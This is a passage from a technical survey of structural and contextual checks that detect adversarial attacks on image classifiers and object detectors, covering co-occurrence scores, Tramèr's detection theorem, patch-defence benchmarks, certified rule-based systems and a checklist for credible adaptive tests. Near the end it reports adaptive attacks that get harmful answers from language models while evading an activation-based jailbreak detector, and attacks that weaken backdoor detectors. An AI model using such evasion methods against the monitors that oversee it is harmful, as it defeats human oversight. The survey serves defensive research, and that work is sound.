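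*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines each object's appearance with its behaviour and its interactions with other objects. For example, vehicles slow down at a stop sign, whatever label the detector gives it, and an attacker with a sticker can't easily control how other vehicles move. PhySense detected and corrected more than 99% of misclassified objects, and the team also tried it on the road with a Tesla Model 3. Yu and colleagues found that it made attacks considerably harder, but they describe it as "not bulletproof" against adaptive attackers.

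### Real scenes that look wrong

A check that flags unlikely combinations of objects will also flag harmless but unusual scenes, such as a cow on a beach. Detectors already make more mistakes on such scenes.

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of objects is with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

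where p(i) is the share of images that contain object i and p(i, j) the share that contain both. The value is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never meet. Suppose that in 10,000 images there are 100 with a toaster, 200 with a microwave and 50 with both. The pair is 25 times as common as chance would make it, and its NPMI is ln 25 / −ln 0.005 = 0.61. If 2,000 images contain a car and only five of them also contain a toaster, the NPMI of that pair is −0.18.

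They then compared how well current models recognised the same kinds of object when the surrounding objects were typical and when they were atypical. Scores with atypical surrounding objects were 5.4 percentage points lower for the detector Co-DINO and 11.0 points lower for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Larger models reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, and more training data did not reduce it. An alarm about an unusual but unmanipulated scene is therefore a false alarm about an attack, but it can still be a useful warning that the model's labels are less reliable than usual.

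Detectors often miss objects that don't belong in a scene, and a language model that reads only the list of detected objects can't flag one that isn't on it. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single objects onto other natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly left the object out instead of mislabeling it.

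Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that detection was best when an object and its background had an intermediate NPMI, and got worse towards both extremes. Co-occurrence is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the surroundings help a detector, and a designer who sets an alarm threshold on it alone can't assume that the scenes with the highest values are the safest.

Setting a threshold properly would require many harmless but unusual images, and few datasets contain them. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, addressed this shortage by replacing objects in COCO photographs with generated ones. A vision-language model then labelled whether each new object suited its scene in the resulting 97,722 images. A designer could use the images with unsuitable objects to estimate how often a context check raises a false alarm on a harmless scene.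 However, a check that uses activations, as SCEME does, might react to traces of the editing as well as to the odd combination of objects.

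## Can an attacker who knows the check satisfy it?

An attacker who knows a structural check can often satisfy it. Adaptive attacks got past AmI on every face and past SCEME in most attempts, and they evaded capsule reconstruction far more often than ordinary attacks did. But these results come from particular attacks, and the failure of one attack doesn't prove that every other would fail. The general question is whether any image exists that would get past the check.

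### Which images would get through

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let A(x) be the set of altered images the attacker could produce from it. This might be every image within a certain distance of x, or every image with a sticker in one place. The network gives an altered image x′ the label f(x′). The check computes a score s for the image and that label, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold τ. The attacker needs a member of the set

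E(x) = { x′ in A(x) : f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′, f(x′)) ≤ τ }.

If this set is empty, no attack on the image can succeed, however much the attacker knows. If it isn't empty, the only protection left is that its members may be hard to find. A structural check therefore helps only to the extent that it empties the set or leaves only images that truly show the object named by the wrong label. When attacks on capsule networks redrew house numbers, many of the resulting images did show the digit named by the wrong label.

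In the toy face example, the check raises an alarm above 3 nats, so the attacker has to stay at or below that threshold. Suppose the attacker wants the label "car". The check then uses the model for cars, in which a wheel has probability 0.95 and each facial part has probability 0.001.

| Active signals when the label is "car" | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes, nose and mouth | 30.6 | alarm |
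| One eye and a wheel | 6.96 | alarm |
| None | just under 3.00 | no alarm |
| A wheel only | 0.06 | no alarm |

The third row is a loophole because the attacker only has to suppress the facial parts, not imitate a car. A lower threshold would close it but would flag more normal images. The table doesn't show whether any allowed change to the pixels produces these signals together with the label "car". That depends on the network and on A(x). An attacker who can replace the whole picture can satisfy the check with a photograph of a car, but then the label "car" is correct.

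### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector, which can refuse to answer, has only a limited advantage over a classifier that must label attacked images correctly.

Treat the network and its check as one system that either outputs a label or raises an alarm. The system is robust on an image x at distance e if it gives x the correct label, and for every image within e of x it either gives that label or raises an alarm. The first condition rules out a system that simply flags everything. Tramèr showed that any such system can serve as the basis for a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust on the same image at distance e/2. The classifier handles an image z as follows:

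1. Run the system on z. If it raises no alarm, output its label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all the images within e/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to produce z. If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within e of x. If the system rejects z, the search must find an accepted image w within e/2 of z, because the system accepts x, which is also within e/2 of z. The distance from x to w is at most e/2 + e/2 = e, so the system's label for w is also correct, and the classifier is right in both cases.

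The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect two flipped bits but correct only one.

The problem with this classifier is the search it requires. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values. If each can change by up to four levels in either direction, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to consider, and no one knows an efficient way to search them for a neural network.

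Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance e/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance e. The detector flags an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to another image within e/2 of it. If an attacker moves an image x by e, the midpoint is within e/2 of both the original and the attacked image. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust around x, so the attacked image either gets the correct label too or is flagged. This detector is also slow, and it flags normal images on which the classifier isn't robust.

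Both results apply to structural checks on perturbations. They still apply when the check reads activations instead of pixels, because the pixels determine the activations.

### Twelve implausible detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to test whether published results were plausible. A system's robust accuracy is at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on normal images).

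For example, one detector for CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged up to 20% of normal images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its network misclassified 5% of normal images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The attacks had a length of up to 4, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The detector therefore implied that a classifier could reach at least 56% accuracy against attacks of length up to 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

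For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. Tramèr thinks these results were more likely overstated than a sign of an unnoticed breakthrough, because most of the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already given reason to doubt such checks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where they evaded all ten detectors they examined. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), later studies broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and then another thirteen.

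The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible or that any particular result is false. A fast robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were slow. Tramèr doubts that letting a classifier run slowly would make it much more robust, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. This argument is based on experience and isn't part of the proof. The theorem also covers only whether an evading image exists, not how hard it is to find. The plausibility test requires error rates at a fixed threshold, so AUROC alone isn't enough to apply it to a detector such as Concept-SAE.

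The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches either. Its proof adds two distances, so it needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't. Suppose a small patch in the top left corner turns x into z, and another small patch in the bottom right turns z into w. A single patch that turned x directly into w would have to cover almost the whole image. The number of changed pixels does obey the inequality, but a detector robust to any change of that many pixels would have to catch scattered changes as well as patches, which is more than patch defences guarantee.

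### Eleven defences against patches

The evidence on patches therefore has to come from experiments. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Most of the patches were meant to hide people. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, averaged over the detectors, for seven of the defences. The last column describes how each defence did when the attacker designed the patch with it in mind.

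| Defence | What it detects | Normal images | Ordinary patches | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7% | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | regions that a network trained on clean images rebuilds badly | 89.4% | 76.5% | more affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | regions that differ from their surroundings | 91.4% | 76.1% | little affected |
| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6% | 71.6% | easily evaded |
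| SAC | regions that resemble patches seen in training | 92.7% | 60.9% | easily evaded |
| Jedi | regions with high entropy | 87.9% | 58.9% | little affected |
| Zmask | unusually strong activations | 91.0% | 56.7% | little affected |
| DIFFender | regions that a diffusion model identifies as patches | 86.6% | 56.2% | less affected than NutNet |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. The defences that held up better used complex or random models, or checked for a property that patches need in order to work.

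The second explanation is more convincing. PAD relies on a large segmentation model through which the attacker can't trace gradients, so the attack instead tried to make the patch resemble its surroundings. ROCK's results under query-based attacks show how much a poorly aimed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. DIFFender's results raise the same doubt, because its randomness makes attacks harder to optimise. By contrast, Jedi checks for high entropy and Zmask for strong activations, and a patch that suppresses these also becomes less effective. But both gave much less protection against ordinary patches.

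The benchmark reused the adaptive attacks from the defences' own papers for five of the defences, including DIFFender, Jedi and Zmask. Three of the four defences that held up best were therefore tested only against attacks their own designers had devised.

Zmask is the closest of these defences to a structural check because it uses internal activations, but it measures only their strength. None of the 11 defences tests whether an object's parts fit together, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a compositional network would withstand an adaptive patch.

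Two of the 11, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come with a proof that covers every patch within stated limits, including adaptive ones. However, they have lower precision and rely on stricter assumptions. Against one ordinary patch attack, they scored between 68% and 72% on two object detectors, while PAD and NutNet scored between 84% and 88%. ObjectSeeker must be given the maximum number of patches and their size, and the amount of computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of patches.

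### What a certified rule guarantees

Some systems that combine sensors with written rules also have proofs. Like KEMLP, they use the rules to correct the label rather than to raise an alarm.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, proved their guarantee in two stages. The first stage limits how far an attack can move each sensor. It averages the sensor's output over many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a method known as randomised smoothing. If the average is p, a perturbation of length C can't move it outside the range

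Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. For p = 0.9 and C = σ, the range is 0.61 to 0.99, so the sensor's answer is still "yes" in the worst case. For C = 2σ, the lower end falls to 0.24 and the guarantee for that sensor is lost.

The second stage finds the worst final answer that the rules could give when every sensor stays within its range. Consider a rule that a cat must be an animal, with a weight of ln 20. If the cat sensor gives c and the animal sensor gives a, the probability of a cat is

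c(20a + 1 − a) / [c(20a + 1 − a) + 20(1 − c)].

Suppose an image shows no cat, but an attack could raise the cat sensor to 0.8. If the attack could raise the animal sensor only to 0.1, the probability of a cat is at most 0.37, so the attack cannot change the correct answer, "no cat". If it could raise both sensors to 0.8, the probability could reach 0.76, and the correct answer is no longer guaranteed.

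Yang and colleagues tested this on 18 kinds of primate, with 25 sensors for the species and the groups they belong to. With σ and the perturbation limit both at 0.5, they could certify 83% of predictions as correct if the attack affected 10% of the sensors, compared with 48% without rules. If it affected half of the sensors, they could certify 56%, compared with 46% without rules. Both guarantees assume that the attack reaches only that share of the sensors, chosen at random. This is a serious limitation, because an altered photograph normally goes to every sensor. Computing the exact guarantee can also be infeasible for large sets of rules, so a looser bound may be necessary.

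Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, removed the assumption about which sensors the attacker reaches by smoothing the whole system at once. They run all the sensors and the rules on thousands of noisy copies of an image and take the most common label. If that label wins on at least a share p of noisy copies, the guaranteed radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, R is about 1. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, no perturbation shorter than R changes the smoothed system's label, even if it targets every sensor. The label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy, shown in the table, is the share of test images whose label is both correct and guaranteed.

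| Images | Radius | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| 12 German traffic signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

The word test comes closest to checking a part configuration. Its rules assign a letter to each position, and any three correctly placed letters are enough to identify a word. The gain on traffic signs was only about one point.

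CARE's guarantee covers only tiny perturbations. The animal photographs have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so a perturbation of length 2.0 spread evenly changes each value by about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels. The same length allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white, but not two, so the guarantee does not cover a visible patch. Certification also takes a lot of computation, because each animal photograph requires 10,000 noisy copies, each processed by more than 85 networks.

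### Does structure make attacks more expensive?

Even without a guarantee, a check might make attacks too difficult for some attackers. How much harder it makes them depends on whether the changes that fool the network also satisfy the check. Suppose each of six changes takes a perturbation of length 1 on its own: changing the face's label to "car", switching off each of the four facial parts, and switching on the wheel. To make all six, the attacker needs a total length of √6, or about 2.4, if the perturbations are at right angles to each other, but only 1 if they all point in the same direction.

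Real networks probably fall between these extremes. For example, the ski-resort attack by Bau and colleagues produced part of the false evidence without extra effort from the attacker. A check should therefore be harder for the attacker to satisfy if it tests evidence that the label doesn't depend on.

CARE supports the idea that many linked constraints help. On the animals, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 22.8% without attribute sensors to 29.2% with ten, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. Adding more ordinary classifiers to a group that voted on the label gained only one or two points. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack on one sensor usually affected few of the others, but this concerns accidental damage to the other sensors, and an adaptive attacker would target them together. The researchers tested a joint attack on the word and letter sensors using the word images,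 and CARE remained more robust than the systems without rules.

Physical limits are a more dependable obstacle. Attacks on SCEME succeeded less often when they could alter only the target object, and a sticker on a stop sign can't make other drivers ignore the sign. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which studies hidden instructions to language models, argues more generally that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties the attacker can't easily manipulate. It also argues that several independent signals are harder to evade than one stronger signal. Two checks on the same activations are not independent in this sense.

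Randomness can help too, as it did when Xiao and colleagues compared random crops, but only if the attacker can't find a change that works for most of the random choices.

Some defences make an attack easier to notice without preventing it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a user's queries. A known adaptive attack still succeeded against it, but only by adding a large amount of noise. A person looking at the image could notice that noise, so it matters much less when only a machine will see the image.

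An attacker who knows the check may be able to satisfy it, mainly because the attacker can steer the activations that the check uses. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports adaptive attacks on a detector that uses a language model's internal layers. The attacks obtained harmful answers in 81% of cases on one model and 90% on another, while the detection rate fell almost to zero. An attacker who controls training has even more freedom, and *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how this weakens some backdoor detectors.

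### What a credible test must report

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) requires that a defence be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and can change strategy in response. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* analyses ten patch defences, and only five of their original papers discussed such adaptive attacks.

A credible test of a structural check reports at least the following:

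- **What the attacker can change and knows.** Carlini and Wagner recommend three levels of knowledge: an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows its design but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. A detector that fails at the first level needs no further testing.
- **Whether the attack aimed at the label and the check together.** Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way of combining the two goals often makes a detector look much stronger than it is, so the test should try several.
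- **The share of all attempts that both fooled the network and escaped detection**, at a stated false positive rate. An AUROC is not enough, and neither is a detection rate that leaves out how often the attack fooled the network.
- **Evidence that the attack was strong.** Its success should never fall when the attacker is allowed larger changes, and it should approach 100% when there is no limit. If the defence blocks gradients or uses randomness, the test needs an attack designed to cope with that.
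- **The number of queries and alarms per success**, if the attacker has no access to the parameters. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks of this kind remain largely unexplored and that researchers often neglect how many queries they need.
- **Results on more than simple images.** Two of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded had made attacks noticeably harder, but only on simple datasets.
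- **A comparison with the best robust classifier at half the distance**, for perturbations. A much better result calls for a stronger attack before anyone believes it.
- **What people see in the images that got through**, because some of these may truly show the object that the network named.
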